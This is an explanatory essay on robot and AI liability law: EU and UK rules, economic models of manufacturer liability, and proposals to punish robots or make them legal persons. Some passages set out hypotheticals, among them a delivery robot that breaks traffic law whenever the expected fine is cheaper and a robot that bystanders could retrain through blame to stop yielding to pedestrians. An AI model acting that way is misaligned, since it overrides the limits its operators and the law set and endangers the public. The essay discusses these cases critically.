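In September 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, such as a patient's claim that a hospital had used a surgical robot carelessly. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's harmful output.

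The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Critics had argued that the product-liability reform and the EU's AI Act made it largely unnecessary. That is mostly true for someone suing a robot's manufacturer over a broken wrist, but less so for someone suing a careless operator, because national law still decides how she must prove fault. The revised product rules also do not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, both among the systemic harms Lemley and Casey describe.

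### Safety duties before sale

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires manufacturers to deal with dangers before they sell a machine, whereas liability law applies after someone is hurt. The regulation replaces an older directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must assess the risks of their machines, including those that will arise as software changes the machine's behaviour. A machine that learns must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct it. If machine learning performs a safety function, such as stopping an arm when a person comes near, an independent body must check the system.

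The Regulation also requires certain learning machines to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. Under the product-liability rules, a robot without legally required recording equipment is presumed defective, which gives manufacturers another reason to install it. The Munich visitor has three years to sue, so the data could be deleted before she does.

The Machinery Regulation may not cover some home robots. It excludes many electrical household appliances, and a manufacturer might argue that this exclusion applies to a humanoid that loads the dishwasher. That would be a strange result, since a humanoid can do far more damage than a dishwasher. Regulators should settle the question before many families own humanoids.

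### Who answers for a self-driving car in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised self-driving car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that takes on continuing responsibility for how the car drives. This is usually the car's manufacturer or software developer. The government can authorise a car only if it judges that the car can drive itself safely and legally. The safety principles for that decision must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers.

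The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, this person is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car signals the user to take over, the immunity ends after a set handover period. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle.

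This is a good answer to Elish's complaint that the nearest human absorbs the blame, but it would not have helped the drivers in Tempe or Key Largo. Rafaela Vasquez was supervising a prototype, and George McGee was using a driver-assistance system. Neither car would have qualified as an authorised self-driving vehicle. People who supervise unfinished systems may be the most likely to take the blame for a company's decisions, and the Act does not protect them.

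When an authorised car breaks a traffic rule, the regulator can issue the company a compliance notice, which requires it to fix the problem, or a redress notice, which requires it to make amends to people its failure affected. The regulator can also fine the company, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A single regulator with all these powers would have been useful in the Cruise case, where state and federal agencies each held some of them.

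The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the regulator false safety information or withhold safety information from it, and individual managers can be guilty as well. The offence is more serious if the danger that the information concerned later kills or seriously injures someone. Cruise's failure to report that its car had dragged a pedestrian is the sort of conduct these offences are meant to deter. The more serious offence probably would not have covered that pedestrian's injuries, because Cruise withheld the information after she was hurt, but it could have applied if another car had later dragged someone.

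Separate inspectors will investigate incidents in order to prevent more of them. Like the NTSB, they are not there to establish blame or liability.

The Act received royal assent on 20 May 2024, but most of it is not yet in operation. Ministers still have to bring its main provisions into force, and the government's timetable puts the full scheme in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the new responsibilities for carmakers and immunity for drivers do not yet apply. The government planned to allow small pilots of taxi- and bus-like services from spring 2026 under separate permits.

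Compensation comes from an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then seek the money from whoever was at fault. This applies only to vehicles the government has recognised as self-driving. For other robots, victims in Great Britain still depend on negligence and a product-liability law from 1987. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products under that law, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The consultation runs until 14 January 2027. Northern Ireland must adopt the EU rules under its post-Brexit arrangements, but Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there by September.

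### Making the manufacturer pay for what is left

Economists judge a liability rule partly by whether it makes people take precautions that are worth their cost. Suppose a robot has a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 million injury over its lifetime, and a $600 part would cut that to 0.1%. The part reduces expected harm by $1,000, from $2,000 to $1,000, so a manufacturer that has to pay for the injuries will fit it.

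But if only half of the victims can prove their case, the part reduces the manufacturer's expected payments by only $500, and the manufacturer saves money by leaving it out. Fitting the part saves money only if more than 60% of victims succeed. Rules about disclosure and presumptions therefore affect how safe robots are, as well as who gets compensated.

In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose going further than the EU. Under their "manufacturer residual liability" rule, people who are careless bear the loss, and the manufacturer pays when nobody else was careless, even if the robot had no defect.

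| Robot's operator | Victim | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Careful | Operator |
| Careful | Careless | Victim |
| Careless | Careless | Operator, victim or both, depending on the version |
| Careful | Careful | Manufacturer |

The rule covers harm that a robot's decisions cause while a human operator has some control over it. It mainly targets what Guerra and colleagues call design limitations, when a robot behaves badly in a situation nobody foresaw. Courts can judge whether an operator ignored an alarm, but they have little idea how much a company should have spent on research. If the company pays for the remaining accidents, it has a reason to work out the right amount itself.

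In the model, expected harm is (wz/r) × p(x, y) × L. The operator uses the robot an amount w, and z is how much the victim does things that expose her to it. The probability of an accident, p, falls as the operator's care, x, and the victim's care, y, increase. L is the loss from an accident, and r is the manufacturer's spending, including research. Suppose w, z, p and L multiply to 100, with spending and harm measured in millions of dollars. Spending $5 million leaves $20 million of expected harm, for a total cost of $25 million. Spending $10 million leaves $10 million of harm, for a total of $20 million. Spending $20 million leaves $5 million of harm, for a total of $25 million. A manufacturer that pays for the harm will therefore spend $10 million, where the total is lowest and another dollar of spending would prevent a dollar of harm.

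Buyers don't need to know which robot is safer, because the safer one should have a lower price. If a robot costs $20,000 to make and carries $2,000 of expected liability, the company has to charge $22,000 to break even. Adding the $600 part lowers that to $21,600. This depends on strong competition, which Guerra and colleagues assume, because a company with few rivals could keep the $400 saving.

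The rule also has a drawback: careful operators never pay for accidents, so they may use their robots too much. The proposed solution is for manufacturers to charge by use. If an hour's work carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 million injury, the fee would be $1 an hour. But nobody can charge pedestrians for walking past a robot, so Guerra and colleagues call the rule only second-best.

The residual rule has a more serious problem when the operator was careless. If McGee's carelessness was the main cause of the Key Largo crash, he would bear the loss, and few drivers could pay $129 million. The victims might still have a separate product-liability claim, but the residual rule would not help them. The EU's approach is better in this case because it lets victims collect everything from the manufacturer of a defective product and leaves the companies and drivers to divide the loss among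 themselves. A combined rule could make the manufacturer pay careful victims first, then let it recover money from careless operators.

### Innovation, insurance and proof

Companies object that strict rules discourage new robots, and the residual rule could discourage even robots that are safer than people. Suppose human drivers on a delivery route injure ten people, four of them through carelessness, while robots on the same route would injure five. If human drivers pay only when they are careless, they pay for four injuries, but the robots' manufacturer pays for all five. The manufacturer therefore pays more in damages even though its robots injure half as many people.

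The solution should be to compensate people injured by human drivers without proof of carelessness too, as Estonia's motor insurance does for bus passengers, not to leave the robots' victims unpaid. Using robots would then rightly cost less, with five injuries to compensate instead of ten. The Directive also demands less of manufacturers than the residual rule, since they owe nothing unless the robot is defective.

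Insurance is a harder problem for small companies. A start-up that has sold 500 robots, each with a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 million injury, should expect one such injury on average and has about a 63% chance of at least one. The Directive allows no cap on what the company owes. An insurer could charge $2,000 per robot, plus its costs, and spread the risk across many companies. But spreading the risk works best when accidents are independent, and accidents involving robots that share software are not. One bad update could injure people in hundreds of homes in the same week. Insurers would need to limit how quickly updates reach the whole fleet, which would also be a useful safety measure.

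The Directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. It allows but does not require states to set up compensation schemes for victims whose defendants have gone bankrupt. A&O Shearman reports that the German parliament asked the government to consider a privately funded compensation scheme and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers. The request is not binding. Compulsory insurance for anyone selling powerful home robots would be a sensible next step.

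Manufacturers also worry that disclosure will let claimants search their records in the hope of finding something. Germany's upper house proposed an explicit ban on such searches, but the final act leaves it out. Claims must still be plausible and disclosure proportionate, which should stop the worst requests if judges apply these requirements firmly.

Residual liability would replace arguments about defects with arguments about carelessness. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to build recorders into their robots to prove when an operator was at fault. The extra evidence would be useful, but a manufacturer that pays only when nobody else was careless has a strong reason to record every lapse by the operator and much less reason to record its own. The law should therefore specify what the recorder stores and give the victim and the operator access to the data.

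## Proposals to punish the robot or make it a legal person

European and British law holds a person or a company legally responsible for what a robot does. A few legal scholars would also let courts convict the robot. Gabriel Hallevy (2010) made the best-known case for this in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, using three models of who is guilty when a machine does something criminal.

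In the first model, a programmer or user commits the crime through the machine, much as an adult might send a small child to steal, and only the human is guilty. In the second, the programmer or user didn't intend the crime but should have foreseen it as a natural and probable consequence of what they did. Only the third model, direct liability, treats the machine as guilty. It doesn't apply to robots that people use only as tools, because Hallevy considers them no different from screwdrivers.

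Most crimes have an external element, such as hitting someone, and an internal one, such as knowledge or intention. Hallevy argues that a machine that has both is guilty. Courts already convict companies, which have no bodies or feelings, and he sees no legal reason to treat machines differently. For machines, he would replace execution with deleting the software, and prison with switching the machine off for a fixed period. A robot with no money would work off its fine.

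The weak point in the case for punishing robots is the internal element of a crime, such as knowledge. In Tempe, Uber's software placed Elaine Herzberg in the car's path before the crash, and the car drove on. If knowledge only means storing accurate information about a danger, the car knew. But nobody wants to prosecute a lift, which would also meet that definition if its door closed on a hand its sensor had detected.

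The legal scholar Ying Hu proposes a narrower test, under which a robot could be criminally liable if its algorithms make nontrivial moral decisions, it can communicate those decisions to people, and it is allowed to act without immediate human supervision. A car that ranks its driving rules and records which ones it broke might meet these conditions. But engineers can quickly reorder the rules in the car's software, so a trial seems a roundabout way to change its behaviour.

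### Crimes without a human criminal

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) seriously consider punishing AI before rejecting the idea. They start with the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program spent $100 in bitcoin each week at an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases but later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

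That case is fairly easy, because prosecutors could have charged the people who supplied the bitcoin or put on the exhibition. Abbott and Sarch are more interested in what they call Hard AI Crimes, in which nobody was criminally culpable or it isn't practical to trace the machine's behaviour to anyone who was. Suppose strangers around the world helped write a program that buys necessities for college students. It learns to look for bargains on new websites, applies a broad definition of "necessities" and orders drugs, which none of its developers could reasonably have foreseen.

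Convicting the program might deter some people from releasing others like it, and it would publicly condemn what happened. Abbott and Sarch also think the program's lack of a guilty mind is a less serious obstacle than it seems, because culpability in criminal law can differ from moral blame, as it does for companies. But they expect punishment to cause problems, including confusion about what criminal law is for, harm to innocent people, and pressure to give machines rights as well as duties. They conclude that modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with broader civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with less disruption.

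This conclusion is even more convincing for robots than for software. A program can run for years on computers whose owners have forgotten about it, but a robot needs somebody to charge its battery and repair its wheels, so there is nearly always an owner or operator to find. Even if that person has committed no crime, they can still pay compensation, hand over the data or stop using the machine.

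### What a fine means to a machine

Punishment is supposed to deter, but a robot can respond to a penalty only if its objective includes one. Suppose a delivery robot chooses the cheapest route, and crossing a closed junction carries a $10,000 fine with a 1% chance of getting caught. The robot counts the fine as an expected cost of $100, so it will cross whenever doing so saves more than that. Raising the fine to $50,000 raises the threshold to $500. If the programmers left fines out of the objective, or told the robot to minimise time instead of money, even a $10 million fine would not change its route.

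Lemley and Casey connect this to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because of the penalties he could face. Few people are like that. Most drivers stop at a red light on an empty road partly because they think they ought to. A robot that only weighs penalties against benefits has no such restraint unless someone programs it in as a separate rule.

Economists often recommend raising a penalty when offenders are hard to catch. If each illegal crossing causes an average of $2,000 of harm and the chance of detection is 1%, the fine should be $200,000. This seems unfair when applied to people. A 10% chance of ten years in prison might deter as well as one year for certain, but it ruins a few unlucky offenders while the rest go free. Lemley and Casey think this matters less for robots, because we are unlikely to feel sorry for them. However, a small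 company whose robot happened to get caught would have to pay the $200,000 itself, and it would have reason to complain that companies whose robots weren't caught paid nothing.

A robot that weighs costs needs a figure for how much a life is worth, but juries tend to punish companies that write one down. If a company then adds the expected punitive damages to its software, the robot will treat injuries as more costly than they are. It may become too cautious to be useful, or put its passengers at greater risk to protect pedestrians.

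The threat of a fine has to influence whoever writes the robot's objective. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Lemley and Casey quote, notes that people punish a human who misbehaves but fix a machine. He regards punishment as a clumsy way of making the same kind of change from outside. Punishing a robot has little advantage over fixing it, because an engineer who can add a penalty for breaking a rule to the robot's objective can usually add the rule itself.

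### Court orders that a robot can follow

A court could order a change in the robot's behaviour instead of imposing a fine, but someone has to translate the order into code. Lemley and Casey describe two ways to do this. One is an if-then rule, such as "if the light is red, do not enter the junction". The other is to assign a cost to entering on red, which the software weighs against everything else. An infinite cost has the same effect as the if-then rule, and both give the court's order lexical priority over everything else.

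An absolute court order has the same drawback as an absolute traffic rule. A car banned from crossing a double yellow line will stay in its lane even if a child runs out in front of it. The programmer could list exceptions, but would then have to decide whether they cover adults, dogs and squirrels, and how much risk of a head-on crash each one justifies. It is easier to assign a numerical penalty to each outcome, but the robot could then break the judge's order whenever obeying it carried a higher penalty.

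An American court can't simply order a company to obey the law, because an order must specify what the company has to do. Lemley and Casey suggest that an order could, for example, require a car to stop if the chance that a pedestrian is about to enter the junction exceeds 0.2%. This rule is precise, but it relies on the car's own estimate of that chance. Uber's software mostly predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's lane, so a car with the same fault could comply with the order and still kill a pedestrian. A better order would also set a standard for how accurate the estimates must be.

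The order may also go to someone who cannot carry it out. A robot's owner usually lacks the skill to rewrite its software and may also lack the legal right. The developer may not know how to make a machine unlearn something it learned on its own. Even a successful change can have side effects. For example, a car programmed to strictly avoid pedestrians may take crowded motorways instead of ordinary streets.

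Lemley and Casey therefore prefer court orders that require a result, let the company decide how to change the code, and allow time for testing. This is sensible if the court restricts the robots' use in the meantime, as Waymo restricted its own cars by keeping them off freeways.

Unlike a ban on future sales, an order to update software can change robots that a company has already sold. This makes it more effective, but it may also change the robot of an owner who had no part in the lawsuit. The owner should at least get notice, and a chance to object if the update removes something she paid for.

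### Reform through "machine guilt"

In The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, the philosopher Zac Cogley argues that future military robots that can tell soldiers from civilians and decide for themselves whether to attack could deserve punishment. Such a robot would have to learn from its mistakes. People learn partly from being blamed, so he thinks engineers should make the robot responsive to blame too. This would require an internal state he calls "machine guilt", which need not be painful. It represents that an action was wrong and how serious the wrong was, and it makes the robot revise how it evaluates similar actions.

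Cogley takes his test case from another philosopher, Robert Sparrow. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Cogley supposes it did so because other enemy soldiers had recently faked a surrender. Sparrow thinks nobody could fairly be punished, because the programmers took reasonable care, the commander didn't choose the target, and the aircraft can't suffer in a way that matters morally. If it could, sending it to war would endanger another vulnerable being, which is what the machine was meant to avoid.

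Cogley replies that suffering matters in human punishment mainly because it helps to produce results such as remorse or better behaviour. He thinks it is better if a robot can improve without pain. He accepts that punishment may by definition require harm, so he uses "punishment*" to mean disabling or destroying a robot in a way that condemns what it did. If we can find no good reason to do this to robots, he thinks we should ask whether our reasons for punishing people are any better.

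That is a fair challenge to anyone who justifies punishment only by its results. But Cogley concedes that engineers could build a robot that revises itself as soon as someone tells it that it did wrong. Punishing that robot would teach it nothing more. The ceremony might still show the dead soldiers' families that their enemies took the deaths seriously, though the families would probably learn more from an inquiry into why a commander deployed the aircraft.

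Machine guilt would also create a security problem. If a robot changes its behaviour when it is blamed, anyone able to blame it could retrain it. Teenagers who shouted at a delivery robot whenever it stopped for pedestrians might teach it to keep going. Cogley limits the robot's responses to criticism from "relevant" people, but the robot would need a reliable way to identify them, and their criticism would need to be right. Ordinary retraining, with tests of the new software before release, seems safer.

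### Switching the robot off

Incapacitation requires less of a robot than any other purpose of punishment, because anything with an off switch can be incapacitated. Lemley and Casey call a court-ordered shutdown the "robot death penalty" and compare it to putting down a dangerous dog. But a robot probably has thousands of copies, and shutting down only the one that hurt someone would make little sense if the others run the same code. The order should cover every machine running that code, unless the fault lies in one machine's hardware. Robots that learn from one another's experience may all have to stop until engineers find the error they learned.

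Lemley and Casey think shutdowns should be rare. A robot that has learned for years may have useful behaviors that are hard to separate from the dangerous one, and deleting its software would destroy both. Engineers can sometimes restore a version from before the problem began and train it differently. California used a milder form of shutdown when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, which did not require deciding whether a car was guilty.

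Another suggestion is to shut down the worst 10% of robots in a category every year. This would push companies to keep improving, but it would remove the bottom tenth even if all the robots were very safe. With small fleets, the ranking could also depend on one or two unlucky accidents. An absolute safety standard that rises over time would be fairer.

### The wish to see someone punished

Retribution is harder to replace with a repair, because it assumes that a wrongdoer deserves to suffer. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that robots will create a "retribution gap". People want to punish someone for a serious wrong, but the robot won't seem to deserve it, and perhaps no human will either. Matthias's responsibility gap concerns whether anyone is to blame, and Danaher adds that people will still want to punish someone even if nobody is.

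As The Gradient explains, Danaher worries that people will pick a scapegoat, such as a programmer who did nothing wrong. He also sees a possible benefit for those who reject retribution, since others might take different theories of punishment more seriously as harms with nobody to punish become more common. One response is to make a commander strictly liable for a robot's actions. That supplies a defendant but doesn't make the defendant deserve punishment, so it only appears to close the gap.

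Danaher may also be wrong that robots won't seem to deserve punishment. In a 2012 experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues, people had to find seven items in a game judged by a humanoid robot called Robovie. The researchers made sure that everyone found more than seven, but Robovie insisted that each player had found only five. A hidden person was controlling the robot, though 71% of participants thought it was acting by itself. Afterwards, 65% held it at least somewhat accountable for its mistake. Nobody held a vending machine accountable, while most held a human fully accountable. Still, blaming a robot for a scoring mistake is very different from wanting it punished.

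*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, reports two studies with a total of 3,559 participants that compared views of legal personhood for machines with views of existing liability rules. Participants wanted to punish automated agents that caused harm, even though they did not think the agents had mental states. They also doubted that punishment would deter anything or give the machines what they deserved, and they were unwilling to let machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay a fine.

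These answers aren't necessarily confused, since people may want an official statement that something wrong happened, and choosing to punish the machine was one way to ask for it. In an earlier experiment with 1,270 people, Lima and colleagues asked about 11 possible rights for robots and AI. Participants opposed most of them but supported protection from cruel treatment. Perhaps many people would want a robot convicted but would dislike seeing it physically abused.

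*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) warns of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's treatment of AI disappoints the public, and calls for more research on what would satisfy victims. Most of the evidence so far comes from people imagining an injury. Someone with a broken spine may care more about who pays for her treatment than about what happens to the robot, or she may care far more about what happens to the robot.

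### Giving the robot to the victim

Mulligan (2018), in *Revenge against Robots*, argues that the law should take the wish for revenge seriously. She imagines a society in which a charity pays everyone hurt by a car quickly and in full, while the driver never thinks about the accident again. Many victims would still feel that they lacked what Mulligan calls satisfaction, which restores a victim's standing in her own eyes and other people's. An apology, a court's judgment or even a duel in which nobody got hurt could provide it.

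Mulligan's main example is a gardening robot that learns to break ground-floor windows instead of pruning bushes. No other robot of the same model does this, and its programmers can't explain it. She thinks the robot itself is best seen as the cause of the damage, just as a dog is the cause of its bite. The law could therefore allow the robot to be taken from its owner. She would prefer to revive a medieval practice called noxal surrender, in which the victim received the animal or object that had done the harm. The victim could then put the robot to work or smash it with a baseball bat.

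Mulligan recognises this could be hard on an innocent owner. If the robot is rare, or worth far more than the damage, she suggests paying its value instead, reviewing its code, or erasing some of its memory so that it has to learn again. The last two are ordinary repairs that also acknowledge the victim. That seems the most useful part of her proposal, because a company could invite the person it injured to hear what went wrong and what its engineers changed.

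The case for letting victims smash the robot with a baseball bat is weaker. Mulligan cites one study in which revenge satisfied people when the offender understood the reason for it, and another in which punishing someone kept people thinking about the offence. A robot can't understand in the relevant sense, so she relies on public recognition to compensate. But if victims' satisfaction would come mostly from recognition, a court could provide that without damaging the robot. She also cites research in which victims who told their stories in court felt better about the result, although they tended to receive less money.

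Destroying the robot could even hurt the victim's claim. If the Munich visitor were given the humanoid that broke her wrist and smashed it, she might destroy the best evidence that its design was defective. If she kept it running, she could end up with months of recordings from inside her friends' home. Any such handover should wait until investigators have copied the relevant data and wiped the rest.

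Revenge would also hurt some owners much more than others. Starship has several thousand robots, so losing one to an angry pedestrian would barely affect its business, but the owner of a single expensive care robot could lose something she depends on every day. Revenge may be satisfying, but it is difficult to defend because it falls hardest on the people with the least control over the software.

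### Electronic persons

Legal personhood could at least let a robot own money and pay its victims. In February 2017, the European Parliament voted 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution on civil law rules for robots. It asked the European Commission to consider several options, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Lemley and Casey say the committee report behind the resolution recommended against robot personhood, but the adopted text lists it as an option to study.

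Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that a legal person made of software could shield the people behind it from liability. Suppose a manufacturer gives each robot $50,000 and makes the robot alone liable. If a robot causes a $1 million injury, the victim gets 5% of her loss and has nobody else to sue.

Shielding manufacturers from liability would also make robots more dangerous. A manufacturer that had to pay the full $1 million for an injury would fit a $600 part that halved a 0.2% chance of it, because the part would save $1,000 on average. If liability is limited to the robot's own funds, and the robot can pay at most $50,000, the part saves only $50 on average and the manufacturer will leave it out.

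Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, a legal person that governments created to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member states, but Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that the states did not owe the Council's debts.

Supporters of electronic personality reply that companies also limit their owners' liability. The comparison is partly fair, and some companies do leave victims unpaid. But a company acts through people. Its directors can go to prison, its managers can change its policies, and its shareholders lose money when it pays a fine. Courts can sometimes hold the owners liable if they abuse the company's separate status. A robot's fund would have no such people to be deterred by the loss of its money.

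Legal personhood is also unnecessary for compensating victims. The law can require a robot's owner or manufacturer to carry insurance, as it does for cars, without the robot owning anything. If the law made the robot a legal person but kept the manufacturer liable too, victims could still claim compensation from the manufacturer, but the robot's separate status would add little beyond administrative work.

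Company law may already let an algorithm become a legal person. Lemley and Casey cite Lynn LoPucki's argument that anyone can bring this about by putting the algorithm in control of a limited liability company. If this works, a designer could place a dangerous robot in a company with almost no assets and no human managers. Requiring such companies to name a responsible person and carry adequate insurance would be more useful than creating another kind of legal person.

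Comparing robots with companies is more useful for working out how to repair companies than how to punish robots. Diamantis has argued that ordinary penalties don't work well on companies and that courts should make them reform how they operate, which Lemley and Casey liken to rewriting their code. Cruise's deferred prosecution agreement did a little of this by requiring a safety compliance programme.

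### Where legislatures stand

In a later resolution, adopted in October 2020, the European Parliament backed away from electronic personality. It said that giving AI systems legal personality was unnecessary because somebody nearly always builds, deploys or interferes with the system that causes harm. The product liability rules that EU countries were adopting in 2026 follow the same approach.

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. In September 2025, a member of the Ohio House introduced a bill to declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, running companies or marrying. A statute is an odd way to settle the scientific question of whether machines are sentient, but the ban on owning property would at least stop people from shifting liability to a robot.

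In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, raised legal personality for AI in a July 2025 discussion paper but made no proposal. Its later proposal to treat software as a product would give victims someone to sue much sooner than legal personality would.

California dealt with the problem most directly. Since 1 January 2026, Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so the maker of Mulligan's gardening robot might win. But the maker would have to explain what it did to test a machine that could learn to break windows.
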